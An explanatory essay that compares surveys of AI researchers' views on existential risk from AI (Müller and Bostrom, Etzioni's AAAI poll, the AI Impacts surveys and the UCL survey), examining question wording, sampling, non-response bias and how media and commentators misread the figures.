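Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, selected figures from this survey more carefully than they were selected for its summary. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he quoted only the most cited authors' estimates of 40 per cent for "on balance good" and 8 per cent for existential catastrophe, although the overall figure would have suited his cause better.

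The 8 per cent is the average probability that the 29 authors gave to a catastrophe, not the share of them who expect one. Two or three could have been nearly certain of a catastrophe while the others gave it no chance, or all 29 could have put it at 8 per cent.

Another misreading appeared in a discussion on the technology forum Slashdot, *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, where one commenter objected that nothing suggested the experts thought superintelligent AI likely, because the question took it as given. The question about outcomes did assume human-level AI, but the respondents had also said whether and when they expected it. Only 7 of the 170 said that its probability would never reach 50 per cent.

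### Etzioni's single question

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, later reviewed both polls in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading experts, and that people who work on AGI might well be predisposed to expect it soon. According to Walsh, Etzioni had a similar suspicion and polled the Fellows to test it.

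AAAI sent the poll to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf, and their answers were anonymous, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The society elects people as Fellows for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41 per cent:

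| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni's respondents included eminent people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI pioneer Ed Feigenbaum.

Some Fellows added comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes a few. One wrote "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another described Bostrom as a professional scaremonger and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

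### From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Etzioni added up the last two rows to get 92.5 per cent, which he described as the share of Fellows for whom superintelligence lies "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to his article's subtitle, if you ask the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

Etzioni's conclusion assumes that anyone who expects superintelligence to take more than 25 years doesn't regard it as a threat. His poll did not test this, and some of the best-known people worried about AI are counterexamples. Bostrom thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work on the problem to start early because they thought the work would take several decades.

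Suppose that in 2016 a Fellow expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone. She ticks "in more than 25 years", and Etzioni counts her among the experts who see no threat. Ten years later her forecast and her fear are the same, but 2045 is only 19 years away, so by the same rule she no longer counts as unworried.

Müller and Bostrom's figures show that in real groups, too, expected dates can be a poor guide to expected danger. The philosophers in Thessaloniki and the most cited authors gave nearly the same date for human-level AI, 2048 and 2050, but the philosophers gave existential catastrophe more than twice the probability. The most cited authors gave a median probability of only 50 per cent that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level AI. Most of them would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, yet on average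 they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 per cent.

Dates do bear on urgency, which Etzioni seems to have cared about most. He told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a time frame of 50 or 100 years or more. Had he written that few leading researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years, his poll would have supported the claim, and it would have been a fair reply to press coverage that made the danger sound imminent. The magazine that published his article seems to have reconsidered the wording, since AI Impacts cites the article under a softer title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The new title is still about threat, which the Fellows hadn't been discussing.

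Etzioni's question was ambiguous even as a question about dates. Müller and Bostrom asked separately for the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Etzioni didn't specify a probability, so a Fellow who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041 could reasonably tick "in more than 25 years", because that was more likely. Walsh found that the two polls look similar if one reads Etzioni's question as asking for the 90 per cent date, but thought the wording too ambiguous and the four options too coarse to support many conclusions.

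### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni's poll "did not ask any questions about a threat to humanity", whereas Bostrom's had. Russell had answered Etzioni's poll himself, choosing "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who don't believe in the danger, even though he was publicly warning about it.

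Dafoe and Russell argued that Etzioni had also misunderstood the argument he was attacking. Bostrom's book rests on an explanation of why superintelligence might do enormous harm, and Bostrom is explicit that his case does not require superintelligence to be close. A poll about dates therefore can't refute it. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should ignore catastrophic climate change because most of it is more than 25 years away.

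They also joked that the headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", counting everyone who didn't tick "never". That headline has the same kind of fault as the original. Etzioni's question presupposed that we would achieve superintelligence, so a Fellow who thought it merely possible had no box to tick, and might have chosen "more than 25 years" to mean that it wouldn't come sooner, if it came at all. "Inevitable" therefore overstates the result, though the poll shows that only a quarter of the respondents were willing to rule superintelligence out.

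Some of their other arguments are weaker as replies to a poll. They listed eminent people who had pointed to the risks, including Turing and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, though such lists have their usual limits. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is a good reason to doubt late dates from experts, but it is equally a reason to doubt the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, or anybody else's.

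When the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, announced the reply, it described Dafoe as one of its research associates. The magazine's author note gave only his Yale post. Readers would probably have wanted to know about the affiliation, but it doesn't affect the argument, since anyone can check that Etzioni's question contains nothing about danger.

### The claim about the 100 most cited

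Dafoe and Russell also made a claim about Müller and Bostrom's results that is harder to check. They wrote that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

The published table gives only averages, 13 per cent for the first outcome and 8 for the second, which add up to 21. That total fits the claim if all 29 people answered 21 per cent. But it would also fit if three people answered 100 per cent and the other 26 answered about 12, and then only about a tenth of the group would have reached the 15 per cent threshold. Averages on such questions are often well above the typical answer, as in the AI Impacts survey.

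Dafoe and Russell may have used the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom said they had put online. If so, the claim could well be right, but the averages don't establish it. "More than half" of the 29 respondents could also mean as few as 15 people, out of the 100 the organisers approached. A reader who sees only "Bostrom surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" will probably imagine a larger number.

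### Etzioni's response

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016, in a short note that the magazine printed beneath the article. He apologised for quoting the Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His only comment on their remaining differences was that "time will tell".

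Etzioni replied graciously but didn't address the main objection. He still described his poll as "unique data on this topic", meaning the risk of AI, and didn't explain how a question about arrival dates could measure belief in a risk. He later wrote another article for the same magazine on how to know if AI is about to destroy civilization. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists the warning signs he proposed, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems. Watching for such signs fits his real position, that the danger is distant and worth monitoring, better than counting the Fellows who chose "more than 25 years".

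### Who had the better poll

Etzioni had the clearer sampling frame. AAAI had elected its Fellows for their work before anyone asked them about superintelligence, so nobody could accuse him of picking people who agreed with him. "80 AAAI Fellows" is also much easier to interpret than "170 experts", a group that combined famous computer scientists with philosophers and people who had travelled to a conference on AGI. But the Fellows are a narrow elite, older than most researchers, and 113 of the 193 didn't answer.

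Müller and Bostrom asked a better question than Etzioni did. They asked directly how human-level AI would turn out and let people give probabilities, so a respondent could expect a good result and still record a 10 per cent chance of disaster. However, they didn't define "existential catastrophe", and people who have to divide 100 per cent among five boxes may put a little in each just for tidiness. Still, anyone who wants to know whether experts see AI as a threat needs to ask a question like theirs.

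The informative part of Müller and Bostrom's survey is therefore the row for the 100 most cited authors, which has both a respectable sampling frame and a relevant question. It has only 29 answers. The obvious next step in 2016 was to put their question about outcomes to the Fellows Etzioni polled, but he asked them only about dates.

In early 2017 Walsh repeated the question about dates with 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts, against 2040 for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample. Walsh also surveyed readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039, so Müller and Bostrom's 170 "experts" had answered this question much like interested members of the public. This supports Etzioni's suspicion about the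 mixture of groups in the earlier sample. The mixture can't be the whole explanation, though, because even Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors gave 2050, about a decade before Walsh's AI authors. Walsh did not ask how dangerous the technology would be.

Both polls are out of date. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might lead to human-level AI, more respondents chose cognitive science (48 per cent) than artificial neural networks (40 per cent), on which nearly all of today's leading systems depend. Larger surveys have since replaced both polls. The first, from 2016, included a question about dates that AI Impacts describes as much like Müller and Bostrom's, but its respondents were authors at major machine-learning conferences. Etzioni's poll is also an unreliable guide to what the Fellows think today, since at least three people who answered it, Hinton, Norvig and Russell,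 signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

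## The AI Impacts surveys and the 5 per cent figure

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a survey that combined the strengths of those polls. Like Müller and Bostrom, they asked how human-level AI would turn out for humanity. Like Etzioni, they used a list that others had compiled for another purpose, in their case researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. They have repeated the survey three times since, and it is usually the source when people say that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

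| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10%, before exclusions |

Grace says the paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was the sixteenth most discussed research paper in the world that year. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which raised the number of invitations to about 20,000. The team kept almost all the old questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so results from different years are comparable.

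### From invitation to answer

For each round, the team looks for an email address for every author of one year's papers, announces the survey, sends a personal invitation and follows up with several reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and respondents receive 50 dollars. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team tests its questions by having people think aloud while they answer them.

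No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. To fit in more questions, the team gives most of them to random subsets of between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents. Each subset resembles the whole group apart from random error. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years because the rest received a different version, though some readers seem to have concluded that the rest skipped it. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90 per cent.

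### Four ways of asking about extinction

Everyone who completes the survey answers two kinds of question that mention extinction. One closely resembles Müller and Bostrom's question about five long-run outcomes, but it assumes that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its worst option is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other kind asks directly for the probability that something will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three versions, and each respondent sees only one. In the general version the cause is "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

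| Question | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| General version | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control version | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| 100-year version | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

In 2016 the team asked only about the long-run effects of AI, and the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 per cent. The median for an "extremely good" outcome was 20 per cent, so the typical respondent was not a pessimist.

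Grace claims that the median researcher in the 2023 survey puts at least a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similar. She combines the different versions of the question on the grounds that respondents were randomly assigned to them. If one group's median is at least 5 per cent for the next 100 years, the other groups would presumably give at least as much for all time. The claim also holds for the long-run question, on which 57.8 per cent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 per cent or more. On that question 38 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, compared with between 41 and 51 per cent on the three versions of the direct question.

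Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the version of the question that mentioned loss of control got higher answers in both years. If the wording made no difference, two random groups would differ by as much as they did in 2023 less than one time in a hundred. Mentioning loss of control probably helped respondents imagine how extinction would happen, which made it seem more likely.

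The gap between the two kinds of question is larger. In 2023 the same people gave "extremely bad" an average of 9 per cent, but gave extinction or disempowerment an average of about 16 per cent. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that the answers would be consistent if some respondents think severe disempowerment is good. Hans Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, might have answered that way, but there can't be many like him. The question format seems a likelier explanation, because having to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes makes people consider the alternatives to disaster, and naming a single probability doesn't.

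Reporters rarely distinguished between the versions of the question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5 per cent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5 per cent was the median for the general version, and the version about loss of control had a median of 10 per cent. The article's description also leaves out the possibility that humans survive but lose power.

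### The rise from 5 to 10 per cent

AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be an error, since the 2023 round had nearly 1,200 more respondents. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that the team then removed those it had invited by mistake. The response rate is 10 per cent if one counts everyone who replied, or 8 per cent if one counts only those the team analysed.

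Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general version of the question in December 2024, up from 5 and 16.2 per cent for the same version in 2023. Some other accounts are harder to compare with the 2023 results. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent from 1,489 answers, but 1,489 is the number of people who answered any of the three versions. The loss-of-control version already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023, so a pooled median of 10 per cent would not by itself show a change.

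The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but opinion moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 per cent until about half the respondents say 10 or more, then jump straight to 10. The 2023 results for the separate versions imply that between 44 and 48 per cent of that year's answers were 10 per cent or more. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 51 per cent were. So the share of researchers who answered 10 per cent or more grew by perhaps three to seven percentage points.

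Even the rise in the mean may be partly noise. If about half of the 1,489 respondents saw the general version of the question, as in 2023, chance alone would produce a difference of two points roughly one time in twenty. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent between the rounds, so a different mix of people may have answered. Researchers' concern probably rose a little between 2023 and 2024, but it may not have risen at all. On the long-run question, concern fell between 2022 and 2023, as the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 10 per cent or more dropped from 48 to 38 per cent.

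The 10 per cent figure is not the field's agreed estimate either. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out that a quarter of the respondents in December 2024 gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concluded that "the field can't agree on anything". That is a fair description of the numbers, and it is a reason not to cite the median as expert consensus. One of his readers replied that the disagreement may matter less for policy, because a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction would both justify trying to greatly reduce the risk.

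The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the attack on Hugging Face and this autumn's argument about extinction, so they can't show what the same researchers think now.

### Does the wording invite alarm?

Scientific American objected that the 2023 survey promoted the idea of an extinction threat by asking researchers how probable extinction was. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part because he thought the questions were written from the point of view of people who already fear catastrophe.

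Grace replies that critics misunderstand what is in the questionnaire. Most of it is about topics other than extinction, such as when AI will be able to carry out particular tasks. One question lists eleven worrying scenarios, including deepfakes, mass surveillance and growing inequality, and half of the respondents saw these everyday risks before any mention of extinction.

The answers to those other questions don't suggest that the survey had frightened respondents. In December 2024, 83 per cent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 per cent of respondents chose a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one. In 2023, more than half thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks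 were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The critics are still right that wording matters, and Grace's own results are the best evidence for this. Respondents gave the worst outcome a much lower average probability when they had to weigh it against four others. If the direct question were the only evidence, readers could reasonably suspect that it produces much of the concern it measures. But the long-run question gives equal space to good and bad outcomes, and its median was still 5 per cent.

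Tim van Erven complains that the survey names no mechanism for extinction, which seems to imply that people would give lower numbers if they had to think about how it could happen. Respondents gave higher numbers for the one version of the question that names a mechanism, however loosely. He could still be right, because a respondent who had to set out each step from today's AI to human extinction might lower her estimate. Nobody has tried this in the AI Impacts surveys.

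### What the silent 85 per cent might think

Most of the people the team invited never answered, which is a more serious problem. Grace points out that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent, but rates fall as the invitation list grows. For more than 20,000 invitations, the analysis predicted about 10 per cent. Grace also compares her rate with the 4 per cent she gives for the UCL survey. These comparisons are a good defence against the charge of carelessness, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

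Suppose we pick 100 people from the 2023 list. Fifteen answer, and six of them (40 per cent) are worried, meaning they put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. The true share of worried people is 6 per cent if none of the other 85 is worried, and 91 per cent if all of them are. From the replies alone, we know only that it lies somewhere in that range. At the December 2024 response rate, the range is even wider, from about 5 to 95 per cent.

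To narrow the range we need an assumption about who answers. If worried people are three times as likely to answer as everyone else, about 18 of the 100 could be worried. A third of them would answer, giving six replies, and 11 per cent of the other 82 would answer, giving nine. The organisers would receive the same fifteen questionnaires and report that 40 per cent were worried, when the true figure was about 18 per cent.

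In general, if *s* is the share of respondents who are worried and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer as others, the true share is *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 40 per cent, this gives:

| Worried people, compared with others, are | True share of worried people |
|---|---|
| half as likely to answer | 57% |
| equally likely to answer | 40% |
| twice as likely to answer | 25% |
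| three times as likely to answer | 18% |
| five times as likely to answer | 12% |

Self-selection can have a drastic effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Its question was adapted from the general version, but the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. Much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to go to such events, though the paper lists several other differences between the surveys, including two years of progress in AI.

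Researchers who got Grace's email had much less reason to select themselves in this way. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the form required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

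Some people might have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others with none. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

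Safety specialists probably did answer more often than others. Grace knows that many of them are keen on the survey, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But they are a small group. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety specialists would presumably choose that answer. Even if all of these people were worried and were three times as likely to answer as anybody else, correcting for this would bring the 40 per cent in the example down to about 36.

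People who refuse to take the survey for the same reason as Dietterich also bias the result towards worry. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Grace thinks principled refusals could account for at most 10 per cent of non-respondents. If they accounted for that many, and none of the refusers was worried, the 40 per cent would fall to about 37. With both corrections it falls to about 33.

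To get from there to 18 per cent, we would have to assume that ordinary researchers with no special interest in the subject were much more likely to answer an email about AI progress if they thought extinction fairly probable. The strongest evidence against this is Grace's finding that the respondents who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent.

That check doesn't rule out that the email appealed to researchers who expect AI to have very large effects, good or bad, which a person can expect without having thought much about the dangers. Such people would tend to give higher probabilities to both extinction and utopia. The 2023 data show some sign of this. Women were two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. Because only about one in ten of the people invited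 were women, their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much, but the same pattern could exist among men.

Another group's lower response rate probably reduced the estimates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

In the example, the evidence supports a true share of about a third. But the 5 per cent median is much less secure than the claim that a large minority of researchers are worried. On the long-run question, if people who gave 5 per cent or more to an extremely bad outcome were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, the true median would be below 5 per cent. If people who gave less than 10 per cent were 1.7 times as likely to respond as the rest, the true median would be 10 per cent. Either difference in response rates seems plausible.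 Grace suggests paying some people far more than 50 dollars to see whether those who answer only for the higher payment are less concerned.

### Careless answers and interested funders

Another objection is that people may say "5 per cent" when they think the chance is tiny. Researchers who don't often work with probabilities may think only of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and pick a small one. In a separate study, college graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

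Grace answers that a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The answers from December 2024 support her. A quarter of them were 1 per cent or lower, so respondents who thought the risk negligible were able to give very low figures. She adds that 10 and 50 per cent were also common answers, and that these are unlikely to be careless ways of writing tiny numbers too. If the 5 per cent were a slip, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject would have given lower figures, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

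These replies make it unlikely that the typical respondent meant one in a million, but they are less convincing about smaller errors. A researcher who writes 5 per cent may not have a settled view that the risk is 5 rather than 2 or 8, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise.

Some critics also suspect that the organisers shape the survey to please their funders. Scientific American put the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little incentive to please anybody. Much of the money goes to the respondents, and she thinks it would be weird to spend 100,000 dollars on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

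The researchers' own views are probably a bigger worry than their funding. People who run a survey on AI risk are likely to care about AI risk, whoever pays them, and may write questions that seem neutral only to them. The best protection is that outsiders can check the work. AI Impacts publishes its questions and has kept almost all of them since 2016, so it can't easily reword them to get a more striking result. It has also released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with the code.

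### The limits Grace concedes

Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent. The dates are the clearest example. In 2023 the team asked half of the respondents for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and asked the other half for the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The 50 per cent date was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's. Respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be badly wrong, although, as Grace says, this doesn't show whether their combined estimate is any good.

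Grace also accepts that nobody knows which disasters the respondents had in mind. The team included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover every outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. She has some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the 5 or 10 per cent. Several respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers commonly say they are more concerned about issues other than extinction.

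Grace thinks the distinction between extinction and a permanent loss of power is unimportant for many purposes, since either would be about as bad as anything could be. But she grants that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because people may imagine different causes for the two outcomes. A reader who pictures engineered viruses will look for different precautions from one who pictures machines running every government and company. The team could ask for the two probabilities separately to learn how respondents divide their estimate.

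## The University College London survey and the 3 per cent figure

Grace's impression is that AI researchers commonly worry more about other things than about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London sent AI researchers a questionnaire that asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Of those who answered, 3.4 per cent wrote something that the team classed as existential risk. The team rounded this to 3 per cent and presented it as a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to long-term, speculative dangers.

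### Who received the questionnaire

The team works in UCL's department of science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, paid for the survey as part of a project on the role of public voices in AI. The team expected researchers to see the technology very differently from the public, so it copied several questions from British opinion polls to compare the two groups. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reported the first results. None of the thirteen findings in its published summary is about existential risk. The 3 per cent figure came later, from the written answers.

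O'Donovan and colleagues drew their list from arXiv because researchers in universities, companies and government all use it. They took papers from four of its sections: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language processing. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they sent randomly selected authors an invitation and two reminders, all in English, and offered no payment.

About 77 per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71 per cent had a doctorate. They came from 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. A sample with more Chinese researchers might have been somewhat more worried, because people who studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction in the AI Impacts survey.

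### Three response rates for one survey

Whether one counts questionnaires begun, completed or analysed matters much more for the UCL survey than for the AI Impacts survey of 2023.

| Stage | UCL 2024 | Share of 99,516 invited | AI Impacts 2023 | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 7,595 | 7.6% | 2,778 | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5,318 | 5.3% | 2,650 | 14% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% | 2,778 | 15% |

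In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace supports her claim that her method is stronger by comparing UCL's 4 per cent response rate with her own 15 per cent. The UCL figure counts only analysed questionnaires, while hers counts everybody who entered any answer. Counted the same way, her rate is about twice UCL's for questionnaires begun and somewhat less than three times UCL's for questionnaires finished. That is still considerably better, and the 50 dollars she paid each respondent probably helped.

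Neither rate means much by itself. Pew Research Center gives two rates for a poll of American adults in August 2024. It contacted 5,961 members of its standing panel and 5,410 answered, a rate of 91 per cent. The rate is 3 per cent if Pew also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew can compare its panel with the national census and adjust for the groups that are missing. Nobody has a census of AI researchers, so O'Donovan and Grace can't make the same correction.

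Grace has better grounds for two other complaints. She writes that the UCL team doesn't appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues only assume that some exists. She also notes that they threw out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. They say they kept only responses from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. It is odd that more than a thousand people finished a questionnaire without ticking it, but it's hard to see why ticking the box would depend on a person's fear of extinction.

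Three in ten people who began the UCL questionnaire didn't finish it, compared with one in twenty for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But 27 per cent dropped out of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, so UCL's figure is not unusual.

The formula from the AI Impacts example also shows how much non-response could distort the 3.4 per cent. If people whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 6.6 per cent. If they were twice as likely, it would be 1.7 per cent. For existential risk to be the main worry of half the field, everyone else would have to be 28 times as likely to answer. So the low response rate casts little doubt on the finding that few researchers name existential risk first, and the coding of the answers matters more.

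### What the researchers wrote

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful and did the work by hand. One member made a first pass through a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team does not report how often two people coding the same answer separately would agree.

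| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Existential risk (16th) | 3.4% |

Even the most common worry appears in only 10.6 per cent of the answers, and existential risk looks less negligible next to that figure than next to 100 per cent. However, more researchers named hype than existential risk, and some of them were complaining about talk of doom. One wrote that people see AI as an evil, as if we lived in a science-fiction film. Another researcher, whose answer the team classed as malicious use, mentioned rogue superintelligence only to say it was not a worry.

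A category's share also depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. The team split worries about how people use AI into malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reported that nearly 25 per cent of answers fell into at least one of the four. It also split worries about advanced AI, but never published a combined figure for them. The "Regulation" category instead groups people who fear too much regulation with people who fear too little.

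### Adding up the worries about advanced AI

Five categories in the UCL table are about powerful or uncontrolled AI, or could be:

| Category | Team's description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Ensuring that AI matches human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
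| Safety | Unspecified fears about AI being unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |
| Sum | | 12.0% |

At most 12 per cent of the answers fell into any of the five categories. The real share is probably lower, because an answer about a rogue system escaping control could count under both existential risk and alignment. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the total would be only 4 per cent, the size of the largest category.

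The separate shares for the four kinds of use add up to 26.8 per cent, and the team's combined figure was nearly 25, so few answers fell into more than one category. With the same proportion of overlap, the 12 per cent for advanced AI would shrink to about 11. But existential risk and loss of control go together more naturally than malicious use and overuse do, so the overlap there may well be larger.

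Some of the 12 per cent may not belong there. The team's example of a typical answer in the "advanced AI" category is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which may not express a fear. Its example for alignment is about trusting AI with important decisions, and a person could worry about that without expecting a disaster. Disempowerment, though, should count in any comparison with AI Impacts. The respondent quoted for that category wrote about the eventual disempowerment of humans as AI systems become more capable, and Grace's question includes permanent and severe disempowerment alongside extinction. For that comparison, 3.4 per cent is therefore a little too low and 12 per cent is too high.

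Karanam admits that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control or alignment. But her headline is about whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, while the survey measured only whether it was their greatest concern.

### A top worry is not a probability

The UCL questionnaire contains a good test of how much the question format matters. Respondents could also tick harms on a ready-made list, either before the open question about worries or elsewhere in the same block. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77 per cent ticked misinformation, but only 8.8 per cent mentioned it in the open question. The smaller number doesn't mean that nine in ten AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and reading the 3 per cent as the share who are concerned about extinction makes the same mistake.

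AI Impacts asked the same people how much various AI scenarios concerned them and how likely they thought extinction was. When respondents rated eleven scenarios in 2023, false information ranked first, as it did a year later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 86 per cent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools and authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, both at 73 per cent. That order is much like UCL's, with misuse and misinformation ahead of runaway AI. Yet the same respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent to extinction or a similar outcome.

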